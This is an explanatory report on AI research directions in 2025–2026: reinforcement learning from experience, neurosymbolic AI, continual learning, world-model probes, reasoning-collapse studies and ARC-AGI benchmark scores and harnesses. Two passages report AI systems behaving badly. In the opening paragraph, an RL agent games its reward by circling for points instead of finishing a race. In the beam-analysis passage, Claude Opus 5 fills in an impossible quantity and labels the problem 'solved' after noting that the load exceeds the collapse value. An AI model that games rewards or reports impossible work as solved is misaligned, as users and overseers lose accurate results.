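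Choosing the reward is also harder outside games because tasks such as managing a hospital well have no clear score. Even in a game, the chosen reward can lead to the wrong behavior. In OpenAI's early days, researchers rewarded an agent for points in a boat-racing game, expecting it to finish the race, but it drove in circles collecting points instead.

Silver nevertheless argues that AI is about to leave "the Era of Human Data". In the abstract of his talk *The Era of Experience*, Silver (2025) gives two examples besides AlphaZero: AlphaProof, which won a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and DiscoRL, which discovered reinforcement-learning algorithms that he considers better than any human design. Both show that the approach works beyond board games. But a computer can check a formal proof and measure how well an algorithm learns, so neither example shows that the approach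 works in fields where nobody can score the result. AlphaProof also began with a pretrained language model, so it is weak evidence that AI can do without human data.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to build a "superlearner" with no pretraining. Its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe a system that would discover everything through its own experience, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs. By September 2026 the company had hired several of Silver's former colleagues, including three who had worked on DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system (Kahn, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, 2026).

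Ineffable Intelligence had released no paper, benchmark score or demonstration by 26 November 2026, according to *When will Ineffable Intelligence publish its first public technical artifact* (2026) by the forecasting company FutureSearch. In October Silver predicted that "extremely strong evidence" for the company's approach would arrive within a year. FutureSearch's median date for a first publication is November 2027, and it gives a 22% chance that nothing appears before the end of 2028. It thinks the first headline result will most likely come from games or simulated environments. A result in a field with slow feedback and no agreed score would be far more informative than another game result, which would add little to what AlphaZero showed.

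LLM developers have taken up much of Silver's method. RLVR is trial and error with an automatic score, applied to a model that has already read what people wrote. Because of that pretraining, the model's first attempts at a proof or a program are good enough to succeed sometimes, which gives it successes to learn from. Silver still disagrees with the LLM companies about whether starting from human writing limits what the system can eventually discover. AlphaZero is some evidence that it does, since it surpassed programs that people had filled with chess knowledge. The Riemann proof is evidence against his view, because a model that had learned from human mathematics proved something no human had.

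### Adding explicit symbols

Neurosymbolic AI combines a neural network with explicit rules, symbols or programs. Typically the network takes in messy data and generates possibilities, while the symbolic part applies rules exactly. This is attractive because an explicit rule works for cases nobody has seen. A program that adds two numbers works for any two numbers, but a network that has learned addition from examples may fail on numbers longer than those in its examples. People can also read a rule and correct it. Marcus has campaigned for this combination for nearly a decade, arguing in particular that AI needs symbolic world models.

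Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs Unreasonable Labs, told the publication Transformer that an LLM is "a very, very dense net". More data and parameters make the net denser, he argues, but holes always remain. In his view, the human mind keeps updating a graph of concepts and can add new ones, such as number or entropy. An LLM's structure and weights are fixed after training, so he thinks it can only recombine what it has stored.

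Cao is right that an LLM's weights are fixed, but this doesn't mean its ideas are. An LLM can define a term in its working notes and use it in later steps, just as programmers define new concepts in a language whose rules are fixed. It loses the new concept once the notes are gone, so Cao's argument supports continual learning more than it supports symbols. He could reply that an LLM can only define concepts its training has prepared it for, but the same may be true of people, and it would be hard to test for either.

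In his company's own example, an engineer asked its platform to design a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and the platform suggested a layered lattice covered in scales, like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor each gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary LLM, and got something similar that looked passable to them, although they are not engineers. Scientists had been publishing papers on such lattices for decades. The platform may have done useful work, but the example does not show that it invented a concept that an LLM could not produce.

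AlexNot offers better evidence for symbols because it contains no neural network. Case and Danger built it to solve ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about coloured grids (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, 2026). In each puzzle, a system sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. AlexNot starts with hand-written detectors for simple patterns. For each puzzle, it generates many small programs, varies the promising ones and keeps those that best balance accuracy against length. It favours short programs because one that reproduces all the examples has probably captured the rule, whereas a long one may just list the answers. It outputs a grid and a program that a person can read.

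AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time and $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger rate this as comparable to the top three contest entries of 2025, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost, although those entries were tested on private puzzles that their developers could not inspect. They then combined AlexNot, which is symbolic, with NVARC, the neural system that had won the contest. The combined system scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, more than either achieved alone, so AlexNot solved some puzzles that NVARC missed.

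A score of 13.33% is still far below what leading LLMs achieve. ARC puzzles also suit this method because their designers deliberately used only a few basic concepts, such as counting and movement, so a programmer can write detectors for most of them in advance. Office work and medicine have no such short list of concepts. Case and Danger adapted the method to recover known equations in physics and biology from sparse, noisy measurements, but they have only sketched how it might handle the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. They do not want the field to go back to purely symbolic AI. Their method does not use a neural network, but they had help with the code from Claude, which is one.

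### Who gets the credit for symbols

GPT-6 Astra came close to solving ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, and the benchmark's organisers reported that it had built precise symbolic models of the games as it played. In one game it kept a compact record of the level, the direction of a central hub and the lengths of several mechanisms, and noted exactly what each control did. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product worked this way. Supporters of his view can also point to Lean, the hand-written proof checker that verified the Riemann proof.

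The obvious reply is that Marcus was right about the notes, but that scaling and reinforcement learning produced them without the redesign he had said was necessary. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, engineers did not give Astra a special symbolic component. They trained a network, and it learned to write symbols because doing so helped it succeed. Lean is a purpose-built symbolic program, but Claude used it as a separate tool, much as a mathematician would.

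Both sides have a point because "neurosymbolic" covers two claims. One is that reliable reasoning benefits from explicit symbols. Recent systems support this well. Astra, for example, did much better when the harness preserved its earlier written reasoning. The other claim is that engineers have to build symbolic machinery into the model, and nothing about Astra's notes supports that. If any model that writes useful notes counts as neurosymbolic, then every reasoning model since 2024 does, and the term no longer distinguishes Marcus's position from that of his opponents. French Tech Journal reports that he and LeCun have both since said that their criticism was aimed at a "pure LLM". This makes their earlier warnings easier to defend but limits them to few of the systems that people now use.

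Outsiders cannot settle the matter because OpenAI has not disclosed whether Astra's training rewarded this style of note-taking, whether engineers supplied examples of it, or whether other software operates behind the model. If OpenAI's staff deliberately taught the model to build symbolic descriptions, Marcus deserves more credit than if it learned to do so through general training. Marcus complained that little is known about how the system works, and he called the robustness of its symbolic models "THE key question". That question is easier to answer because anyone with access can change the games and check whether the notes stay accurate.

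### Learning after release

Continual learning would remove the limitation behind Cao's argument if developers could prevent catastrophic forgetting. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) says that attempts to keep training LLMs have damaged what they first learned, whereas human brains consolidate new memories during sleep with little harm to old ones.

A model with two weights, u and v, shows how learning a new skill can destroy an old one. Suppose the old skill requires u = 1 and does not depend on v, while the new skill requires u + v = 4. Training on the new skill starts from u = 1 and v = 0. Gradient descent raises both weights equally, because both help equally, and stops at u = 2.5 and v = 1.5. The model has gained the new skill and lost the old one. Setting u = 1 and v = 3 would have given it both, but nothing in the training kept u at 1.

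Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, supplies that instruction. Developers first estimate how much each weight matters to the old skill. They then train on the new skill with an added penalty for moving the important weights:

new loss + λ Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the old value of a weight, Fᵢ is its importance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, F is large for u and zero for v, so training ends at u = 1 and v = 3, where both skills work. The method cannot help if the skills need different values of the same weight. If the new skill needed u = 3, a penalty as strong as the new loss would leave u at 2, which is wrong for both skills.

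An LLM has billions of weights, most of which serve many skills, and nobody has a complete list of the skills to protect. A simpler remedy is replay, in which developers mix old training examples with the new ones so that gradient descent keeps correcting any damage. Replay requires access to the old data and more computation for every update. With either method, developers also have to repeat their safety tests because the weights have changed. These drawbacks help explain why companies prefer to store what a model learns as text outside the model. Stored text works well for facts and instructions, but it is less clear whether it can replace practice at a skill that people find hard to describe.

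World models may be easier to update than LLMs, because a robot can check its prediction after every action. The difference between the predicted and actual embeddings is the same error that developers minimise in training, so the robot can measure it without a teacher. *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (NYU Center for Data Science, November 2026) describes work by Wang, LeCun and two colleagues on a model that adapts while it plans, for example when the lighting changes or an object is lighter than expected. Adapting in this way is a more limited goal than lifelong learning. A robot can adjust its grip for one light object and then forget the adjustment, but an assistant that learns on the job would have to retain thousands of such lessons for years without losing its original skills.

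## Controlled experiments on reasoning and internal models of the world

LeCun builds world models deliberately, but a network that only learns to predict the next item in a sequence might also acquire one, because tracking the state of the world behind the sequence helps it predict. Researchers can test this by training a small network on a world so simple that they know its exact state at every moment, then checking whether the network represents that state internally.

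### What a predictor learns about its world

In Othello, two players place discs on a 64-square board and flip any opposing discs they trap. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-style network on lists of Othello moves. They never showed it a board or the rules, but nearly all the moves it predicted were legal. To find out whether it was tracking the position, they trained a probe, a second and much smaller network, to predict from the first network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. The probe got fewer than 2% of squares wrong. When it received the activity of an untrained network instead, it got about a quarter wrong.

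A probe can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it. Li and colleagues therefore edited the network's activity mid-game until the probe's reading of a square changed. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the edited board. This is much stronger evidence than the probe alone. Transformer cites the study to support the view that world models can emerge inside a next-token predictor.

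Two years later, Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less favorable result with New York taxi routes. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions until the networks gave almost flawless directions, then checked whether the networks had a consistent map. The onward routes possible from a junction don't depend on how a taxi got there, but the networks often treated them as if they did. The map the researchers reconstructed from the networks' directions contained streets that do not exist. Closing 1% of the real streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%.

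The networks gave good directions despite having a bad map because many partial rules, each valid on common routes, can produce the right turn nearly every time. Only a test with detours can distinguish a network that has an accurate map from one that relies on many such rules. The training data was partly to blame, since networks trained on random routes formed more coherent maps than those trained on efficient trips.

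In 2025 Vafa and different colleagues tried the same idea on physics. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted the planets' positions well. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, and searched for the formula that best matched its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Their formula made no physical sense, and it changed when they used a different sample of solar systems.

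Kepler, however, also described the planets' orbits accurately, decades before Newton explained them. A network is unlikely to learn to represent forces if its training doesn't reward it for doing so. The orbit experiment therefore shows that a network can predict accurately without finding the underlying law, but it doesn't show that networks cannot find one. All three experiments also relied mainly on small networks trained on a single kind of sequence, so they provide little evidence about how coherent an internal model would result from a much larger and more varied training set.

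### Reasoning as puzzles grow

Making a puzzle bigger without changing its rules, similarly to closing streets, moves a model away from familiar conditions. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) used four puzzles this way. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

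The team tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, against versions that answered without extended reasoning. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator checked every move. The ordinary versions did as well or better on small puzzles. Reasoning helped on medium-sized ones, and on large ones the accuracy of both versions fell to about zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this collapse began at seven or eight disks. As puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of their token budget left. Giving them the correct algorithm made no difference.

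In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), Marcus took this failure on the Tower of Hanoi as a sign that such models are very unlikely to reach AGI, since Herb Simon had solved the puzzle with AI in 1957. He conceded that many people also fail with eight disks.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment's design, partly because long solutions do not fit into an answer. At ten tokens a move, 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens and 13 take about 82,000, more than the 64,000 Apple allowed. This justifies ignoring results for 13 disks or more, and the Apple team has since dropped them. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen suggests that models misjudge how much room they have and stop early, and one model's output stated that it was stopping to keep the answer short. That cannot explain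 most of the failures, because a model that stops early leaves a correct but incomplete list. In eight-disk puzzles, Shojaee and colleagues found the first wrong move at around move 40 of 255.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still had trouble at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together in a dialogue did worse, often moving disks back and forth without progress.

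Lawsen was right about River Crossing. A boat that holds three cannot get six or more pairs across, so Apple had marked models wrong for not solving puzzles that had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues now count only cases with fewer than six pairs, and point out that the models they tested mostly failed from three pairs, which takes 11 moves. But the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases, Gemini handled 100 pairs in a boat that holds four, and had most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat that holds three, where very few sequences work.

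Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one, although he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The Apple team answered that such programs are probably in the training data, and that a student who uses software to compute integrals has not shown an understanding of calculus. That objection is fair in a study of unaided reasoning, but someone who wants to know what an AI system can do has no reason to forbid it to write a program.

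#### Knowing the method and carrying it out

A model that can write the program but cannot follow it for 255 moves has a problem with execution. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested execution on its own. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number, then named words and asked for a running total. The task required no planning, yet without written reasoning even the best of the open models in their main comparison fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Part of the cause was that earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. When the researchers planted errors in the record of a model's earlier answers, its later answers got worse.

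Reasoning models did not show this effect, and they completed far more steps in a single answer. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Small improvements in accuracy per step can produce such jumps. If errors are independent and permanent, as LeCun assumes, a model that gets each step right with probability p has an even chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

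Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, went much further by changing the harness. They solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning. In each call, the model received the strategy and the current position and returned one move. The harness discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, and accepted a move once it was three votes ahead of any other. If single answers are right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, this voting rule picks the wrong move about once in a billion steps.

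The result shows that a system can be reliable even when its individual steps are not. But people supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps with one right answer each, which is the hard part of most real projects.

#### What newer models do

In newer models, the collapse mostly still happens, but on harder puzzles. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles. GPT-5 Pro succeeded about 80% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%, and both generally reached higher difficulty levels than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in Apple's study. The models' ranking varied by puzzle, though. In the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got past the fourth level.

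Utsho and colleagues argue that genuine algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually, so a sudden collapse is a sign of shallow pattern-matching. That inference is weak, because a constant error rate per move would also produce a sudden collapse in the Tower of Hanoi, where each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that makes each move correctly with probability 99.5% would solve five disks 86% of the time, eight disks 28% of the time and ten disks less than 1% of the time, without any change in how it reasons.

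Two of the 2026 experiments also produced conflicting results on Sudoku. In Utsho and colleagues' test, nearly every model failed at every level, and GPT-5 Pro passed only the easiest. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 solved four of five hard puzzles in Solo, a version of Sudoku, after missing all five easy ones. Since GPT-5 did better on the hard puzzles, something other than the Sudoku itself probably caused its failures on the easy ones. Utsho and colleagues count any formatting error as a failure, which may explain some of their result.

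Other puzzles in the second study show the same sudden drop in accuracy as difficulty increases. In each of Tents, Keen and Dominosa, GPT-5 scored five out of five at the normal level and zero out of five at the hard level. The drop in effort that Apple reported appeared in only some puzzles. GPT-5's average output fell from about 17,800 tokens to 5,400 in Galaxies, but rose from 13,800 to 40,000 in Keen.

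### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

RLVR could be teaching models to solve problems they could not solve before, or it could be making them more likely to use a method they had already learned in pretraining.

Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, the chance that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, so its pass@100 is about 87%. A high pass@100 suggests that the model already had the ability, even if a user who asks once will rarely see it.

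In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models caught up and often overtook them. A simple example shows how training can make a model much more reliable while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose the original model solves each of two problems 2% of the time, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 2% to 45%, but the average chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts falls from 87% to 50%.

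Shojaee and colleagues found a similar convergence between reasoning and ordinary models on MATH-500, an established set of mathematics problems, when both could use the same total number of tokens. The gap was wider on the 2024 edition of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and wider still on the 2025 edition. Newer problems may need more reasoning, or the older ones may have leaked into the training data. There is some support for leakage, because people scored better on the 2025 edition than on the 2024 edition, while models scored worse. Reasoning models also kept a clear advantage on medium-sized puzzles, which suggests that the convergence on familiar mathematics does not extend to all tasks.

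Results from longer training further weakened Yue's conclusion. In *ProRL* (2025), Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the original model failed every attempt and the trained one succeeded. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. On some mathematics that it already did well, more training narrowed the range of problems it could solve, as Yue had reported. A model with a 1% success rate on a problem has about an 8% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so failing every attempt does not prove that an ability is absent. But chance is unlikely to explain a consistent pattern across many problems.

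The distinction between selecting existing abilities and teaching new ones matters less for long tasks than it seems. If a proof takes 100 steps, and RLVR raises a model's chance of picking a sound step from 90% to 99% without teaching it any new kind of step, its chance of finishing the proof rises from about 0.003% to 37%. One could say that RLVR merely selected what was already there, but the original model would need around 26,000 attempts for an even chance of success, and someone would have to recognise the one that worked.

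### Changes that should not matter

A person who can solve a mathematics problem can still solve it when the names and objects in it change. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues used a test called GSM-Symbolic to change the names and numbers in school mathematics problems, and found that the models of the time lost accuracy. Adding an irrelevant clause cut some models' scores by as much as 65%.

Rewording tests sometimes measure something other than what they were meant to. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe an experiment on tracking other people's beliefs, in which a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly inferred that she would expect chocolate, but it often gave the same answer when the bag was transparent. In 2025 other researchers found that many such errors disappeared when the text stated what follows from the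 bag being transparent. The model had trouble with what people can see through, which gives some support to LeCun's view of text, but its errors were not simply due to an inability to represent beliefs. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) adds that many rewordings introduce ambiguity, so a changed answer is not necessarily a mistake.

Little of the weakness remains on the original kind of school problem. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems. When the model reasoned in words, altering the problems lowered its accuracy by only 1.3 percentage points and turned a right answer into a wrong one in 1.8% of cases. But five models in *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models* (2026) frequently switched between right and wrong answers when the same problem appeared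 as a story, a sentence or an equation. Those models had to answer directly, which may account for much of the difference.

Larger models also tend to be less affected by errors in their reasoning. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), researchers planted an arithmetic mistake in the middle of a model's reasoning. Accuracy fell by 56% for Gemma 3 4B, a small model, but by only 7% for GPT-5.2.

In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) asked 12 models to analyse steel beams. Some beams carried a load beyond the point of collapse, so one of the requested quantities had no valid value and the right response was to decline. The researchers separately asked the models to calculate the load at which a beam collapses and the speed at which a spinning disk bursts.

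| Model | Impossible beams rejected | Possible beams solved | Limits calculated precisely enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 9 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 10 of 10 |

Opus 5 failed even though it could do the arithmetic. For one beam loaded 30% beyond its limit, it wrote that the load exceeded the collapse value, then filled in the impossible quantity and labelled the problem "solved".

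Ambiguous wording could explain some of these answers. The original version did not specify which of two beam sections governed the strength at the middle support, and most of the "impossible" beams become possible if one assumes the stronger section. Yang and Wang therefore ran a version that stated the rule, but Opus 5 still rejected only four of 20.

They then created 40 new beams and 40 new disks, half of them impossible, and varied the question. When they asked only whether the load or speed was possible, Opus 5 rejected all the impossible designs, including ones it had accepted when asked for a full analysis, and none of the possible ones. It could judge feasibility, but often did not act on that judgement while completing a form. This is a serious fault for an engineer who feeds the answers into other software, but it is much easier to work around than an inability to reason, because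 the engineer can ask about feasibility separately.

Opus 5.5 rejected all 20 of the same beams, so testing only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 could have led to the wrong conclusion that LLMs in general calculate limits without respecting them. A failure of this kind shows how one model behaves under one set of instructions, and the next model has often not shared it. Improvements may also not carry over to new cases. Clearer instructions on when to decline, or a different answer format, produced more rejections on the original beams but did not do so consistently on the new designs.

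## Benchmark scores over time

An unchanged benchmark can show how fast performance is changing as developers release new models. The ARC-AGI series is especially useful for this because François Chollet designed it to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, rather than the skills it already has. On the third version, the best score by a commercial model rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 100% in November. About 30 of those percentage points depend on the software around the model.

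### Grid puzzles: versions 1 and 2

The first version, from 2019, consists of coloured-grid puzzles like those AlexNot tackles. The solver infers a rule from a few examples, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle.

Scores rose slowly at first, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. LLMs that answered immediately still did poorly as developers scaled them up. Progress came from methods that adapt to each puzzle. In 2024 contestants reached 53.5% with test-time training, which briefly trains a network on a puzzle's own examples before it answers. OpenAI's early reasoning models also made a breakthrough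 at about the same time.

Version 2 came out in March 2025 with the same format but rules that take several steps to apply. People need about 300 seconds for each puzzle. The best contest entry that year solved 24% of the puzzles. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed a score of 95.8% for GPT-6.2.

The Foundation suspects that practice explains part of the rise. A developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles, check its solutions automatically and train it on the reasoning that worked. After enough of this, the hidden puzzles resemble ones the model has practiced on. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used 3 for green and 6 for magenta in its reasoning. This is the standard ARC numbering, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. ARC puzzles were therefore almost certainly in the training data, though nobody outside Google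 can tell how many points they added to the model's score.

A more recent result also suggests that specialised practice can raise scores substantially. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a network with just 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on version 2's public leaderboard. Nobody would call so small a network generally intelligent, yet it beat the previous year's winning score.

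### Games without instructions: version 3

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. An easy first level introduces each game, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and rely on ideas such as solid objects, symmetry and gravity that people acquire early in life. The designers published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 harder ones private, so developers cannot train on the games used for official scores.

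The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take:

level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the human baseline for the level and a is the model's count. If people need 10 actions and a model needs 20, the model scores 25% for the level. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Squaring the ratio further lowers the score of a system that tries everything until something works. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth five fifteenths, so a model that matches people on the first four levels and fails the fifth gets 67%. A model can earn a little extra by beating people on a level, but no game can contribute more than 100%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning between moves does not lower the score.

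The Foundation tested each game on ten members of the public who had never seen it, and accepted the game if at least two of them finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that somebody solved each one, which is much weaker than claiming that a typical person solves them all. For each level, the baseline h is the median number of actions among the testers who completed it. OpenAI estimated from the Foundation's logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A player who finished every level with 44% more actions than the baseline would get the same score.

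When the benchmark launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. A model that matched people on the introductory level of every game and completed no other levels would have scored about 7%, so these models mostly fell short even on the introductory levels. The Decoder reported in *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, also scored below 1%.

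The table below shows later scores on the hidden games. The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The provider adapter also lets a model keep its private reasoning from one move to the next.

| Month (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
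| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard-harness scores in the last three rows come from Faisal, who took them from the results ARC Prize released on 4 December. ARC Prize's page lists one score per model without naming the harness. The 97.7% it lists for Fable 5.2 is presumably the adapter score, since its scores for the GPT-6 models and Gemini 4 Argon match their adapter scores.

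When scores jumped in July, the way models played also changed. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and solved five that no model had solved before. Astra used a similar but more precise method, writing compact notes for which Marcus argued symbolic methods deserved credit.

ARC Prize uses action counts to detect slow learning. Before launch, it expected even a model that could solve the games to need many more actions than a person. Astra, with the adapter, learned faster than people as measured by action count. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, as ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

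However, counting actions measures only the experience a player gains inside the game. It leaves out a person's lifetime of other experience and Astra's training. Astra cannot have memorised the games, because they are private, but it may have practised on similar ones, as the Foundation suspects happened with versions 1 and 2. Astra's 99.9% run also cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set, compared with about $13 a game before bonuses for the human testers.

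### Why the harness matters so much

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July. The model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, so OpenAI's engineers doubted that simple grid games were beyond it. They investigated and report their findings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and its short notes on them, but not that reasoning, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the history once the text passed 175,000 characters. One frame has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 40 frames. By the third level, a model could therefore no longer have the evidence for a rule it discovered on the first.

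OpenAI turned on two settings that its own products use. One keeps private reasoning between moves, and the other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text because it no longer kept rediscovering the rules.

Memory made an even bigger difference to Astra. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% with extended reasoning turned off. With the standard harness, it scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort, 17.5% at low effort and 35.2% with none. One possible explanation for why no reasoning beat low effort is that a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps.

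Some engineers have gone further and built harnesses for this kind of game. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes one in which the model attaches a prediction to each batch of moves, so that every batch tests its theory of the game. This harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 85.1%. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against the game so far, and use it to plan moves. They reached about 99% with two Claude models, although they reran low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result. ARC Prize warns against reading much into any score on the public games, and to illustrate this it released a harness that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

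### Does the score belong to the model?

OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3". TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that Astra's 99.9% score came from the model combined with a harness, while OpenAI sells the model. It adds that many reports, including TNW's own, compared that score with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

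There is a good case for the standard harness because it gives every model the same conditions and passes on all the information needed to solve a game, provided the model decides what to write down. A person with a poor memory and a notebook could solve the games this way, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should too. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's July result by saying that leaving out each company's special settings keeps comparisons fair.

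The argument for the adapter is that it tests the system people actually use. Any developer can turn on the same settings, and they contain no information about the games. The human testers also remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier. A test that erases a model's reasoning after each move partly measures how well the model takes notes, which is worth knowing but isn't what most people mean by learning a game.

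The more of the engineers' own understanding of a task goes into a harness, the less the resulting score should count as evidence of the model's ability. Retaining a model's reasoning helps with any long task. Telling a model to treat the game as physics and write its laws as a program gives it a strategy that someone chose for games of this kind, and such strategies may not transfer. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. Astra's 99.9% is therefore fair evidence of what an LLM can do with an ordinary working memory, whereas the 85% and 99% from specialised harnesses partly reflect their designers' understanding of the task.

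The adapter also can't account for most of the progress between July and September. Sol with retained reasoning and compaction scored 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra with the adapter scored 99.9% on the harder private ones. The model improved greatly under either arrangement, and ARC Prize has reported scores for both since September.

### The 2026 contest and ARC-AGI-4

ARC Prize also runs a contest for open systems, which must run on limited hardware without internet access. Four teams passed 85% on version 2 in 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%. On version 3, the company Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

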